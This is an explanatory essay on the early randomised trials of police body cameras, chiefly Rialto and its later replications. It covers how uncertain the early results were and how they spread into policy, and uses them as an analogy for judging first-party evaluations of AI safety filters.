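# Police body cameras and AI safety claims: how much weight an early positive result deserves

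## What were body cameras expected to change, and how is that tested?

A police body camera is a small video and audio recorder that an officer wears on duty. The first randomised trial began in Rialto, California, in February 2012 with 54 officers. *The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force* (Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland, 2014) reported that officers in the trial used force about half as often on shifts with cameras. A later trial in Washington, D.C., included 2,224 officers. *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock) found no detectable change in force or complaints in that trial.

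Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems now publish similar first results, in which a developer adds a safeguard, tests it and reports a large fall in harmful behaviour. Body cameras can help show how much weight such a result deserves before anyone has repeated it, because later evidence about the cameras is now available. Interpreting that evidence requires knowing what people expected the cameras to do and what a trial can measure.

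### The camera and the theory behind it

The camera usually sits on the officer's chest, collar or glasses and points outward, so the footage shows what the officer faced but little of the officer. Recording starts when the officer presses a button or, on some systems, when an event such as drawing a Taser triggers it. Many models also temporarily store the most recent footage, say the last thirty seconds, and save it when recording starts, so the file includes the moments before the officer decided to film.

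Departments set their own rules on when to record. Rialto told its officers to film every encounter with the public, except those involving informants or sexual assaults of minors, and to tell people they were on camera. Washington required officers to start recording as soon as a call came in or they initiated any action themselves. Officers do not always follow these rules. O'Keeffe (2026), in *Suffolk officers fail to comply with body camera policies in increasing numbers*, reported that officers in Suffolk County, New York, had not followed camera protocols in more than half of the internal affairs investigations that a county commission reviewed. Internal affairs units investigate suspected misconduct, so the rate of noncompliance on ordinary shifts may be lower.

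Ariel and colleagues combined two ideas to explain why filming would change people's behaviour. The first is self-awareness. People who know they are being watched pay more attention to how they look and keep closer to social norms. The second is deterrence. A recording makes rule-breakers more likely to be caught, and people avoid acts they expect to be caught for. Deterrence needs a supervisor or a court that might watch the footage, but self-awareness could work even if nobody ever did.

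There was little direct evidence on body cameras in 2012, so the Rialto researchers made a sensible extrapolation from fixed surveillance cameras. Across 44 studies, fixed cameras in public places had reduced crime by a modest 16%, with much of the effect coming from car parks. The researchers reasoned that fixed cameras are a weak deterrent because offenders doubt that the cameras will lead to their capture, and that a camera worn by the officer in front of them and announced aloud would be a much stronger one.

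Either mechanism can act on the officer, on the citizen or on both. An officer may hold back, or a citizen may calm down and give the officer less reason to use force. The public hoped cameras would restrain the police, while many officers valued them as protection against frivolous complaints, according to *Body‐worn cameras’ effects on police officers and citizen behavior*, a review of 30 studies by Lum, Koper and colleagues (2020).

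The theory has a weak point on the citizen's side, because the citizen has to notice the camera. In several studies that Lum and colleagues cite, most people could not remember whether the officer had worn one. In *Is There a Civilizing Effect on Citizens?*, Patterson used observations of 166 police encounters in Tempe, Arizona, and found that only two (1.2%) met every condition for a camera to calm someone down. The cameras were generally running, but often the citizen was unaware of the camera or was not agitated to begin with. A camera that matters in very few encounters could still reduce force if those are the encounters in which force happens, since force is even rarer. Rialto recorded about 1.5 incidents per 1,000 contacts before its trial.

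An experiment in Miami Beach addressed the awareness problem by putting a conspicuous "VIDEO & AUDIO" sticker on the cameras. According to the trade site Police1, the result contradicted the assumption that more visible cameras reduce force further.

Cameras might also cause harm. An officer who is too conscious of being filmed might hesitate, lose control of a situation and get hurt. An officer who would once have let a minor offender go might make the arrest, because leniency on film can look like favouritism. Since cameras could plausibly help or harm, their effects had to be tested in trials.

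### Counting force and complaints

Most trials evaluate cameras using departments' existing counts of uses of force and complaints, neither of which directly measures how officers behave.

A use of force is physical force above the level at which a department requires officers to record it, and that level varies by department. In Rialto it meant anything beyond basic control or a compliance hold, such as pepper spray, a baton, a Taser, a police dog's bite or a firearm. The trial recorded whether officers used force, not how much, so three officers subduing one suspect counted as one incident. Washington counted every incident that its policy required officers to report and separated serious from less serious ones. Raw counts from the two cities are therefore not comparable. Comparing two groups of officers within one city is more reliable because the same rule covers both.

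The larger difficulty is that officers report their own use of force. Ariel and colleagues cite an estimate that officers use force twice as often as official records suggest, and that low-level force is the most likely to go unrecorded. Cameras may also change what officers report, because an officer who knows that footage exists has more reason to write up a shove. Recorded force could then rise while actual force fell. Yokum and colleagues conceded that their data could not reveal a drop in unreported force, but they found a large drop implausible given that reported force barely changed.

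Even if force is counted accurately, a drop may mean that officers became more patient or that citizens became more cooperative. The Rialto researchers said they could not tell which.

A complaint is a formal grievance that a member of the public files against an officer. Complaints may fall because officers behave better or because people complain less about the same behaviour. For example, someone who threatens to complain and then sees the video may drop the matter, whether or not the grievance was justified. Departments often uphold 10% of complaints or fewer, so investigations seldom establish what explains the total. The Washington study at least combined complaints to the police with complaints to an independent office, so its figure depended less on how any one office treats complainants.

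### Reading a trial

Suppose a town has 100 patrol officers. The chief draws 50 names from a hat, and those officers wear cameras for a year. The other 50, the control group, work without them. This is a randomised trial. Because chance decided who wore a camera, the groups differ in temperament, experience and district only by luck. Over the year, the officers with cameras log 12 uses of force and the control group logs 20. The rate ratio is one group's rate divided by the other's, here 12/50 divided by 20/50, or 0.6. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

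The chief can also cite a before-after comparison. The 100 officers used force 64 times in the year before the trial and 32 times in the trial year. This does not show that the cameras halved force, because force also fell among the control officers, who had no cameras, from about 32 incidents to 20. Perhaps the year was quieter, or the department changed what it records. Perhaps it bought cameras after an unusually bad year, and the next one would have been better anyway. The cameras may also have contributed to the control group's drop through spillover, in which they influence officers or shifts that the trial counts as having none, for instance because those officers work beside colleagues who wear them. Spillover makes a trial understate the cameras' effect, while a quiet year makes the before-after comparison overstate it. The before-after figure alone cannot distinguish spillover from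 a quiet year.

Then there is luck. With so few incidents, a handful of bad nights could have produced the gap between 12 and 20. A confidence interval gives the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, by convention at the 95% level. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, explain the usual method. It works on the logarithm of the ratio, because a halving (0.5) and a doubling (2) are opposites and only the logarithm places them at equal distances from no effect. The standard error of that logarithm, a measure of how far chance is likely to move it, is roughly the square root of one over each count added together:

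√(1/12 + 1/20) ≈ 0.37

Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives an interval from 0.29 to 1.23, so the town's data are consistent with anything from a 71% fall in force to a 23% rise. This is a null result, which means that the data don't distinguish the effect from zero, not that cameras do nothing.

Now suppose a city of 1,000 officers runs the same trial and records 196 incidents with cameras and 200 without. This is also a null result, but it is far more informative because its confidence interval excludes any reduction close to 50%.

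| | Incidents with cameras | Incidents without | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town, 100 officers | 12 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.29 to 1.23 |
| City, 1,000 officers | 196 | 200 | 0.98 | 0.80 to 1.19 |
| Both, pooled | 208 | 220 | 0.95 | 0.78 to 1.14 |

The formula for the standard error uses only the incident counts, so a trial with two dozen incidents is small for this purpose even if it covers thousands of shifts. The formula also assumes that incidents are independent. If cameras are assigned to whole teams, or a few officers account for most uses of force, the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

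Some officers assigned a camera will not use it. Trials normally keep these officers in the camera group, as the Washington trial did. Excluding them would leave the more conscientious officers in that group, so the two groups would no longer be divided by chance. The trial therefore estimates the effect of issuing cameras, which may differ from the effect of being filmed.

The last row of the table is a meta-analysis, which pools the studies into one average. Each study's weight depends on its precision, and the town contributes about 7% of the total. This simple version assumes that cameras have the same true effect everywhere, whereas Lum and colleagues used a random-effects model, which lets the true effect differ from place to place. That variation matters for decisions because an average close to 1 could mean that cameras do nothing anywhere, or that they halve force in some cities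 and double it in others. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, recommend showing the spread with a prediction interval. It estimates where the effect in a new place would probably fall, which is more useful to a police chief elsewhere than the average.

### Three questions inside "replication"

When people ask whether a finding "replicates", they may mean any of three checks. An analyst could redo the arithmetic from the town's incident log, the town could run the trial for another year, or other towns could try it. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) calls a result reproducible if the same data and methods give the same answer, replicable if a new study of the same question with its own data agrees, and generalizable if the effect also appears in other settings or populations. Because this definition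 of "replicable" can include studies done elsewhere, it helps to reserve the word for repeats under conditions close to the original.

A result can pass one check and fail the next. It can be calculated correctly and still be due to chance, and an effect that is real in one town can be absent in another. Washington differed from Rialto in size and in its recording rules, and its trial randomised officers, while Rialto's randomised shifts. Washington's null result therefore bears mainly on whether the effect appears elsewhere, and only indirectly on whether the Rialto figure was right for Rialto.

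*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) gives a rough base rate for how often positive findings hold up when studies are repeated with new data. It covers 274 positive claims from papers published between 2009 and 2018. The new studies used the original materials where they could and were typically large enough to detect the original effect almost every time. They found a statistically significant result in the same direction for 151 claims, or 55%. So if we know nothing else about a published positive finding in these fields, the chance that a repeat will succeed is only a little better than even.

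### The same tools applied to AI

An AI safety measure is a training method, filter or other technique meant to reduce harmful behaviour by an AI system or harmful use of it. Suppose a company builds a filter to stop its chatbot from helping people make weapons. Its staff write 1,000 requests for such help and send each one to the chatbot with and without the filter. They count 200 harmful answers without it and 20 with it, a ratio of 0.1.

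In some ways this is a better experiment than any police department can run, because the same system receives the same requests under both conditions. An unusually quiet year can't distort the comparison, and the effect can't spread between colleagues. The confidence interval is also narrow, roughly 0.06 to 0.16, but it accounts only for chance variation in which requests the staff wrote. It doesn't show how well the filter would work in other settings, where people may phrase their requests differently to get past it.

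The company's test is also a first-party evaluation, meaning a test of a measure by those who made it, sell it or run it. A third-party evaluation comes from people independent of the developer. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, call such independent work a cornerstone of AI accountability and argue that developers cannot find every critical flaw in their own systems, particularly when people use them in settings nobody considered during development. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, compared 186 developer reports issued at model release with 248 later sources, most of them independent. They note that people choosing a system commonly rely on the developer's published results instead of running their own tests, partly because reading a report takes no computing power.

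Police trials can also be first-party. Farrar, one of the three Rialto authors, worked for the Rialto police. In Washington, Yokum worked in the city administrator's office and Ravishankar in the police chief's. Both trials had insiders among their authors, but only Rialto's reported a large effect.

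## What did the first body camera studies find?

Rialto is a city of about 100,000 people in San Bernardino County. Its police department had 115 sworn officers when the trial began, and all 54 who worked front-line patrol took part. Over the following year they used force 25 times, and all of the trial's findings about force come from those incidents.

### How Rialto set up its trial

Ariel and colleagues had two reasons for rejecting the obvious design, which was to give cameras to half of Rialto's officers for a year. The officers patrolled in changing teams and sometimes in pairs, so those without cameras would often have worked alongside those with them. And with 27 officers in each group, the trial could have reliably detected only a very large effect.

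The researchers randomised by shift. The department ran 19 twelve-hour shifts a week, each with about ten officers on patrol. Every week a computer program randomly assigned each shift to be either a camera shift, when every officer wore a camera, or a control shift, when nobody did. This continued for 12 months from 13 February 2012 and produced 489 camera shifts and 499 control shifts. To check that officers followed the schedule, the researchers compared it with the hours of footage and looked at footage from sample dates.

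The researchers calculated in advance that 988 shifts would give them an 80% chance of detecting even a small effect. That was optimistic, because they based the calculation on the number of shifts, and officers used force on only about one shift in forty. The shifts were also not independent, because the same 54 officers worked both with and without cameras. An officer who got used to holding back on camera might have held back off camera too. The researchers acknowledged this, and that officers who knew their assignment beforehand might have behaved differently because of their expectations. By chance, the control group had more night shifts, 197 against 169. A gap of that size is unremarkable, but if officers use more force at night, it made the cameras look slightly more effective than they were.

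### Eight incidents against seventeen

Officers used force 8 times on camera shifts and 17 times on control shifts. Ariel and colleagues divided the control rate by the camera rate and published a ratio of 2.08, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.91 to 4.78. Dividing the camera rate by the control rate instead gives 0.48, with an interval from 0.21 to 1.10. The best estimate is that cameras roughly halved the use of force, but the data were compatible with anything from a 79% fall to a 10% rise. Because the interval includes 1, this was a null result by the usual standard.

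A second analysis in the article divides the incidents by the number of recorded contacts with the public. Officers used force 0.33 times per 1,000 contacts on camera shifts and 0.78 times on control shifts. The difference was 0.14 standard deviations, and it was statistically significant because its interval, from 0.015 to 0.265, excludes zero.

The published rates imply that officers recorded more contacts on camera shifts, so dividing by contacts widens the gap slightly, which is enough to make the two analyses disagree. The rough formula for a ratio of two counts gives a per-contact ratio of 0.42, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.98. If just one of the 17 control incidents had happened on a camera shift instead, the upper end would have been about 1.14. Contacts may also be the wrong denominator, because an officer wearing a camera may log a brief conversation that would otherwise have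 gone unrecorded. This lowers the rate of force per contact even if officers use just as much force.

Rialto's police chief released the results in March 2013, more than a year before the journal article. Farrar (2013), in *Self-Awareness to Being Watched and Socially-Desirable Behavior*, called the effect on force significant, and it was significant in the model he used for the counts. He also printed an odds ratio, which is nearly the same as a rate ratio for events this rare, but its interval included 1.

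| Analysis of the same 25 incidents | Ratio, camera shifts to control shifts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Farrar, model of counts | 0.40 | 0.16 to 0.96 |
| Farrar, odds ratio | 0.47 | 0.20 to 1.10 |
| Ariel and colleagues, model of counts | 0.48 | 0.21 to 1.10 |
| Rates per contact, rough formula | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.98 |

All four estimates show force falling by about half, and their intervals have upper ends near 1, some just below it and some just above. Whether the result is reported as "significant" therefore depends on the choice of method. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's website for rating programmes, lists the fall in force as statistically significant and rates the Rialto programme "Promising".

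Farrar also looked at what happened in each incident. In all eight incidents on camera shifts, the footage showed someone physically attacking the officer or resisting arrest. In 5 of the 17 on control shifts, officers used force without facing a physical threat. One would expect this pattern if cameras mainly prevented unnecessary force. Control shifts had no video, so the details of those incidents came from what officers wrote afterwards. If anything, officers' own accounts should make them look better, which makes the contrast more interesting, but it still rests on only five incidents.

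### The fall in complaints

The Rialto trial is also famous for a fall in complaints, from 24 in the year before the trial to three during it. This is a before-after comparison. The randomised comparison rests on only three complaints, two from camera shifts and one from a control shift. Under the researchers' model, the complaint rate on camera shifts could have been anywhere from a fifth of the control rate to more than twenty times that rate.

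Ariel and colleagues stated clearly which comparison was which, but other people often lost the distinction when they repeated the numbers. Motherboard's *Researchers Release Full Data from 2012 Police Body Cam Study* unusually emphasized how few incidents the headlines were based on, yet it attributed a widely quoted 60% fall in force to the difference between 17 incidents and eight, which is a fall of 53%. The 60% comes from comparing the whole trial year with the year before, when officers used force 61 times according to White's *Police Officer Body-Worn Cameras* (2014), a review for the Justice Department.

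The sources give different baselines. Farrar counted 28 complaints and 60 uses of force in 2011, while the journal article reports 24 complaints and 67 uses of force for the year before the trial. The 67 equals Farrar's 60 for 2011 plus the 7 he lists for the first six weeks of 2012, and the article's count of contacts also combines those two periods, so its "year" seems to have lasted thirteen and a half months. The article's complaint rate before the trial, 0.7 per 1,000 contacts, fits 28 complaints, not 24. These discrepancies don't change the finding, because a fall to three complaints is large from either 24 or 28.

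Complaints in Rialto varied widely before the cameras arrived, with 36 in 2009, 51 in 2010 and 28 in 2011, but the three received afterwards were far below that range, so something clearly changed. The cameras may have caused the drop, or the department may have changed how it received and screened complaints. White noted that nobody knew whether any of the departments in the early studies had made such a change. A third possible cause is that the chief was personally running an experiment on his officers' conduct, and they knew it.

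Force also fell on the control shifts. If the 60 uses of force in 2011 had been spread evenly, about 30 would have occurred on half of the year's shifts, but the control shifts had only 17. Ariel and colleagues interpreted this as spillover, which would mean that the trial understated the cameras' effect. They may be right, but this reading counts either outcome in the cameras' favour. If force had stayed high on control shifts, the difference from camera shifts would have been evidence that cameras work. The fall was instead taken as evidence that cameras also reduce force on shifts without them. The researchers conceded that officers might have changed their behaviour simply because they were in a study, or changed what they reported, and that the researchers could not rule out a change in reporting.

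### Who ran the trial, and what they made of it

Farrar managed the trial while he was chief and, according to White, based his master's thesis at the University of Cambridge on it. Ariel and Sutherland were academics. Taser, the stun gun manufacturer, supplied the cameras and the software that stored the footage. Motherboard reported that Cambridge paid for the study. White's review therefore classed Rialto as a study with a comparison group but no independent evaluator.

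Ariel and colleagues warned that Rialto was a small force with a dedicated chief, and that cameras might not work the same way where the person running the study had less influence. They did not know how consistently officers had switched the cameras on or told people about them. They estimated that cameras returned about four dollars in benefits for every dollar spent, but called the estimate crude. They ended their article by calling the trial "but one experiment" and asked police forces, governments and researchers to replicate it before considering the policy more widely.

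In 2019 Ariel and colleagues published a corrected results table and said the correction changed neither the findings nor their interpretation. They may have been fixing an error that appears in a manuscript version of the article. The table there gives the upper end of the interval for force as 2.08, which is the estimate itself, while the text gives 4.78. Anyone who read only the table would have thought the result much more precise than it was.

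The same team's *Post-Experimental Follow-Ups* (Sutherland, Ariel and colleagues, 2017) found that Rialto's falls in complaints and in force during arrests had lasted for four years after the cameras arrived. The team concluded that officers do not get used to the cameras and return to old habits. The follow-up makes it much less likely that the original result was due to a quiet year. But it extends the before-after comparison, so it can't separate the effect of the cameras from that of any other lasting change in the department, such as new management or a different way of handling complaints.

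### The British pilots

Rialto's was the first randomised trial, but British police had been testing cameras since 2005. After some small trials, police in Plymouth began a 17-month project in October 2006 with 50 head-mounted cameras. They trained 300 officers, who could sign out a camera whenever they wanted one. White reports that complaints in the first six months were 14.3% lower than in the same months a year earlier, and that nobody complained about an officer who was wearing a camera. The police had also aimed to cut crime by 10% where officers used the cameras, but crime there barely changed.

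The absence of complaints against camera wearers in Plymouth may reflect who wore the cameras and when, rather than an effect of the cameras. Officers may be more likely to sign out a camera if they expect to behave well or expect an encounter to go smoothly. Plymouth had no comparison group to check this against.

Two Scottish pilots have the same problem. Renfrewshire used 38 cameras for eight months, and Aberdeen started with 18 for three months. Together they recorded more than 5,000 encounters, which led to five complaints by White's count and seven by a later one. In Aberdeen, only one of 62 assaults on police was on an officer with a camera. The evaluators reasoned that because about 30% of the officers on patrol had cameras, those officers should have suffered about 18 of the assaults. White pointed out that this assumes officers with and without cameras had the same assignments,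 kinds of encounters and amount of time on patrol.

Most of the British studies focused more on evidence than on police conduct. The pilots in Plymouth and Scotland reported more guilty pleas or faster ones. *Trialling body worn video cameras for City of London Police* describes a four-month Essex pilot that looked at how often officers solved domestic abuse cases. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organisation, cites two small UK trials in which cameras seemed to raise the share of solved cases that ended in a criminal charge. These are real potential benefits, but they provide little evidence about whether cameras restrain officers.

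### Mesa, Phoenix and Orlando

Mesa, Arizona, gave cameras to 50 officers in October 2012 and compared them with 50 demographically similar officers without cameras. Over the first eight months, people filed 65% fewer complaints against the officers with cameras (8) than against the others (23). The rough formula gives a ratio of 0.35 with an interval from 0.16 to 0.78, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

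Selection is a more serious worry, because officers who volunteer for cameras may be the kind who get few complaints anyway. Katz, Choate and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating the Impact of Officer Worn Body Cameras*, report that 25 of Mesa's camera officers had volunteered and the department had picked the other 25 at random. But the camera officers do not look like an unusually well-behaved group, since they had drawn 30 complaints in the year before they got the cameras, close to the comparison officers' pace during the study. With the cameras, their rate was on course to fall to 12 a year.

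The police department directed this part of the evaluation, and researchers at Arizona State University studied other outcomes. Ready and Young (2015), in *The impact of on-officer video cameras on police–citizen contacts*, examined how the same 100 officers dealt with the public and what they thought of the cameras. They used 3,698 reports the officers filled in after encounters, according to The Journalist's Resource, so their study is not a second check on the complaint figures.

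Early results from Mesa also suggested that recording rules affect how often officers record. For six months the department told officers to record their contacts with the public whenever practical, then let them decide when to record. Recordings fell by 42% after the change, from 2,327 to 1,353.

The first Phoenix study ran longer and had outside evaluators. In April 2013 the department gave cameras to every patrol officer in one half of the Maryvale precinct and none to those in the other half, with 50 to 55 officers in each. The assignment was not random, and the two areas differed somewhat, with the camera area being poorer. Over the next 15 months, complaints against the camera officers fell from 40 to 31, while complaints against the comparison officers rose from 66 to 73. Complaints against patrol officers in the rest of the city rose by 45%.

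Comparing the changes is better than a simple before-after comparison, because whatever pushed complaints up across Phoenix presumably affected both halves of Maryvale. Katz and colleagues described the changes as statistically significant, but the counts alone don't seem to support that. Dividing the camera officers' change by the comparison officers' gives a ratio of 0.70, and the rough formula, extended to four counts, gives an interval from about 0.39 to 1.25. The Maryvale comparison therefore suggests that complaints fell by about 30%, but it is also consistent with no effect.

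Some of the report's other findings need the same care. Katz and colleagues wrote that investigators were less likely to uphold complaints against camera officers than against the comparison officers. Their table shows the reverse for the period with cameras, when investigators upheld 8 of 31 complaints against camera officers (26%) and 13 of 73 against the others (18%). Officers' survey answers showed no significant difference in how many complaints they had received. Resistance to arrest, which should have dropped if cameras calmed people down, more than doubled in both areas.

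The Phoenix officers also recorded only 13% to 42% of incidents, depending on the month. That could mean the cameras would have had a larger effect if officers had used them more often, or that the fall in complaints had little to do with filming.

A trial in Orlando, Florida, randomised officers instead of shifts. Jennings, Lynch and Fridell reported in 2015 that the 46 officers assigned cameras were less likely to use force over the year than the 43 without them, and received fewer serious complaints. This design reduces one weakness of Rialto's because no officer switched between the two groups, although officers with and without cameras still worked in the same department.

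### What a careful reader could have concluded in 2015

| Study | Who wore the cameras | Compared with | Main result on conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plymouth | Any trained officer who signed one out | The year before | 14% fewer complaints |
| Renfrewshire and Aberdeen | Some officers on patrol | Nothing | Few complaints, few assaults on camera wearers |
| Rialto | All 54 patrol officers, on random shifts | Shifts without cameras | Force about halved, interval includes no change |
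| Rialto | The same officers | The year before | 88% fewer complaints |
| Mesa | 25 volunteers and 25 officers picked at random | 50 similar officers | 65% fewer complaints |
| Phoenix | All patrol officers in half of a precinct | The other half | Complaints down 23%, against a rise of 11% |
| Orlando | Officers picked at random | Officers without cameras | Less force, fewer serious complaints |

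The results pointed the same way almost everywhere, which deserves some weight, because if cameras did nothing, we would expect complaints to have risen in a few of these departments. But departments that tried cameras and saw no change had less reason to report it, so a reader in 2015 could not assume that these were the only pilots.

The evidence was stronger for a fall in complaints than for a fall in the use of force. Complaints fell in several cities, in studies with different designs, and the Mesa figures were hard to attribute to chance. The only result that got much attention, Rialto's 88% fall, was the least informative because it had no control group. Phoenix had a smaller fall, but its study did include a control group. The better comparisons suggested that complaints fell by perhaps a third, with wide uncertainty, but did not show whether officers were behaving better or people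 were complaining less about the same behavior.

The early evidence on force came from Rialto and, later in 2015, Orlando. Both were small randomised trials that found less force with cameras. It was reasonable to think that cameras had probably reduced force in Rialto, but that the reported halving was more likely to be too high than too low, because small trials with striking results tend to exaggerate. An effect near zero elsewhere would not have been very surprising. Neither study suggested that cameras increased force.

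White's review reached a similar view before the full Rialto article was published. Of the five studies it covered, only the Phoenix study had both a comparison group and an independent evaluator, and it was not randomised. White, who had reported early results from Phoenix, advised departments to proceed cautiously and called independent research urgent. A department of Rialto's size, with 25 incidents a year, would need about 16 years to record the roughly 400 needed for a reasonably precise estimate, so the answer had to come from much larger police forces.

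## How did the first results become policy?

Some American police departments had body cameras before Rialto had any results, when they had no randomised trial to go on. The Bureau of Justice Assistance, which distributes federal grants to local police, lists Modesto, California, with 131 cameras and Oakland with 350, both in programmes that began in 2011. The Rialto results gave existing supporters of body cameras a number to quote, and within eighteen months a series of deaths at the hands of police had made adopting them urgent.

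### From Rialto to a New York courtroom

On 7 April 2013, a few weeks after Rialto's chief released his figures, Randall Stross's *Wearing a Badge, and a Video Camera* (2013) brought them to a national audience in The New York Times. Stross gave the counts behind the percentages and reported the before-after figures separately from the comparison of shifts, but did not discuss how uncertain either was.

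Stross called the results striking because complaints had fallen by 88% "even with only half" of the patrol officers wearing cameras at any one time. That detail could equally have raised doubt about whether the cameras caused the drop.

Four months later a federal judge quoted the same sentence. She had found that New York's police were stopping and frisking people unconstitutionally. On 12 August 2013, in *Floyd et al v. The City of New York et al*, she ordered remedies, including a one-year camera pilot in the precinct with the most stops in 2012 in each of the five boroughs.

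The city's policing expert mentioned cameras in passing at the trial. When the judge asked what he thought of them, he said they were a good idea but that he had no opinion on them in this case. Most of the judge's own reasons for favouring cameras didn't depend on Rialto. She had to judge the stops from officers' brief paperwork and from testimony given years later, and video would have shown what happened. She also expected recordings to reduce mistrust and protect officers from false accusations. In a footnote, she wrote that if officers sometimes used more force than necessary, cameras "will inevitably reduce such behavior", but she cited no study for this.

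The judge mentioned Rialto last, as a reason to hope that officers would benefit as well as civilians. She cited the newspaper, used only the fall in complaints, and ended her quotation just before "to 3 from 24", so readers of the order could not see how few complaints there had been. She recognised that New York's police force was far larger and concluded that cameras could prevent more violations there. Ariel and colleagues later treated Rialto's size as a reason for caution instead.

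The order was more careful than the evidence it cited. The judge told a court-appointed monitor to work out how to measure the cameras' effect on unconstitutional stops, and the parties were to decide after a year whether to end the programme or expand it. But the police didn't start the pilot until April 2017, and by then most large departments had already decided whether to use cameras.

### How the numbers lost their qualifications

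Later in August, a second New York Times story, *In California, a Champion for Police Cameras* (2013), contrasted Rialto's enthusiasm with the New York mayor's anger at the court order. It described falls of 88% in complaints and almost 60% in use of force, both from before-and-after comparisons. Rialto planned to put cameras on all 66 of its uniformed officers on every shift from 1 September, which would leave no shifts without cameras for comparison.

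The manufacturer, TASER, went further and called the technology "proven to reduce police complaints and use of force". The claim appeared in *New Pricing Makes Tech Affordable for Every Agency*, a press release for an offer that cut the price of one camera from $949 to $499 until June 2014. An executive put the reductions at 90% for complaints and 60% for use of force. The release named no study or city and gave no baseline for the percentages. Readers could not have known that the 90% came from a fall to three complaints in one town, or that TASER had supplied the cameras for the trial. No reading of the evidence justified the word "proven", and the journal article had not yet appeared.

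Later publicity named its sources but made them look more independent than they were. Law Officer's *San Diego Police Department reports 47% drop in use of force* credited the Rialto figures to Cambridge University without mentioning that Rialto's police chief had run the trial. It also cited Arizona State University for a fall in complaints in Mesa, although the Mesa police had directed that part of the evaluation.

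People still repeat that force halved and complaints fell by 90% as if both figures were the same kind of evidence, but the first comes from a randomised comparison and the second from a before-after one. *Big test of police body cams defies expectations*, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's reprint of an October 2017 New York Times report, described both comparisons correctly, but many retellings gave only the percentages. The report also noted that the manufacturer, by then renamed Axon, had sold more than 300,000 police cameras worldwide and still cited Rialto on its website.

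### Police killings and federal money

In August 2014 a police officer in Ferguson, Missouri, shot and killed Michael Brown, an unarmed Black 18-year-old. Protests followed there, and in Baltimore in 2015 after Freddie Gray died in police custody. Lum and colleagues describe the result as urgent public demand for cameras at a time when a supplier had products ready to sell. A presidential task force considered cameras as a way to reduce the use of force and make policing more transparent. National civil rights groups supported cameras on condition that departments adopted rules to protect the public.

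*Developments in the Law*, a 2015 article in the Harvard Law Review, criticized the enthusiasm for body cameras as a tendency to seize on the "most readily available solution to a complex problem". It pointed to the death of Eric Garner in New York, where the officer wasn't indicted despite graphic video. This is a good argument against expecting footage to guarantee punishment, but it doesn't show whether wearing a camera would have changed what an officer did.

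The federal government then helped pay for the cameras. Lum and colleagues report that the Justice Department provided $20 million in 2015. The Star-Advertiser's higher figure, more than $40 million, is the total that police departments had received from the federal government by October 2017. More recently, Congress set aside a separate $20 million for cameras worn by federal immigration officers.

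These sums are all small compared with the cost of running cameras. Police agencies had about 119,000 cameras in service in 2016, so $40 million comes to roughly $340 per camera. That would about cover the device but leave little for video storage, which is the biggest expense. Riverside County, California, agreed in September 2026 to pay up to $32.69 million for 2,086 cameras with five years of storage and support, or about $3,100 per camera per year. Federal grants may have persuaded departments to start, but local taxpayers took on most of the cost.

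### How many departments adopted cameras

The best adoption figures for this period come from the Bureau of Justice Statistics, the Justice Department's statistical agency. *Body-Worn Cameras in Law Enforcement Agencies, 2016* (Hyland, 2018) reports that 47% of the country's 15,328 general-purpose law enforcement agencies had acquired cameras, including agencies that were only testing them. Of the agencies with cameras, 57% had issued them to everyone who was meant to have one, which works out to about 27% of all agencies.

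Other writers often report shares of the agencies that had acquired cameras as shares of all agencies. Hyland found that, among agencies with cameras, 60% of local police departments and 49% of sheriffs' offices had fully deployed them. Police Chief Magazine's *The Evidence Base for Body-Worn Cameras* and Lum and colleagues both presented these as shares of all departments and sheriffs' offices, which are actually about 28% and 23%. Lum and colleagues also called the 60% a near doubling since 2013, which implies that a little over 30% of local departments had cameras that year. The comparable figure for 2016 is the 48% that had acquired them, so the growth was closer to 50%.

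Large departments were the most likely to have cameras but the least likely to have finished issuing them. About 80% of local departments with 500 or more officers had acquired cameras by 2016, but only about one in eight of those had fully deployed them, and 42% were still running pilots.

The table shows adoption alongside the research available at the time. The 2014 count comes from White, and the figure of 70 studies comes from an earlier review that Lum led. The 2020 adoption figure is Axon's, as quoted in Reason's *The Minneapolis shootings underline the advantages of body cameras* (2026).

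| Year | Research available | Adoption in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Rialto's results released, but not in a journal | A little over 30% of local departments had some cameras |
| 2014 | Five studies | No national figure |
| 2015 | Orlando's small trial added | 95% of large departments had cameras or had committed to them |
| 2016 | No count | 47% of agencies had some, 27% had fully deployed them |
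| 2018 | 70 studies by the middle of the year | No national figure |
| 2020 | 30 studies of behaviour with a comparison group | 79% of officers worked in departments with camera programmes |

The 70 studies include surveys of what officers and the public thought of cameras, which is why a later review found only 30 that compared behaviour with and without them. The 2015 row matters most because it shows that nearly every large department had committed to cameras when the available studies had used only a few dozen each and none had tested them across a large police force. A department that runs a pilot can still change its mind, so the 95% figure overstates how final the commitments were. But few departments designed their pilots to find out whether cameras worked. If many had, the later review would have found far more than 30 studies comparing behaviour.

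### The other reasons for buying cameras

In the 2016 survey, only 34% of agencies that had acquired cameras chose reducing the use of force as a reason, though they could choose several. This suggests that Rialto's figure for force did not persuade all these departments. Around 80% chose each of four other reasons: officer safety, better evidence, fewer or more easily resolved complaints, and lower legal liability. Agencies also commonly cited accountability (74%) and stronger prosecutions (70%). Reducing force was a more common reason in big cities, where 63% of departments with at least 500 officers chose it. Agencies reported these reasons after buying the cameras, so they may not match the reasons that decided the purchase.

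Several of these reasons still hold if a trial finds no detectable effect on the use of force. Video of a disputed arrest is useful evidence even if the camera changed nobody's behaviour, and it can clear a falsely accused officer. But such benefits need their own evidence before they can justify the cost. Trials can also measure officer safety and complaints, and could find that cameras fail to improve those too.

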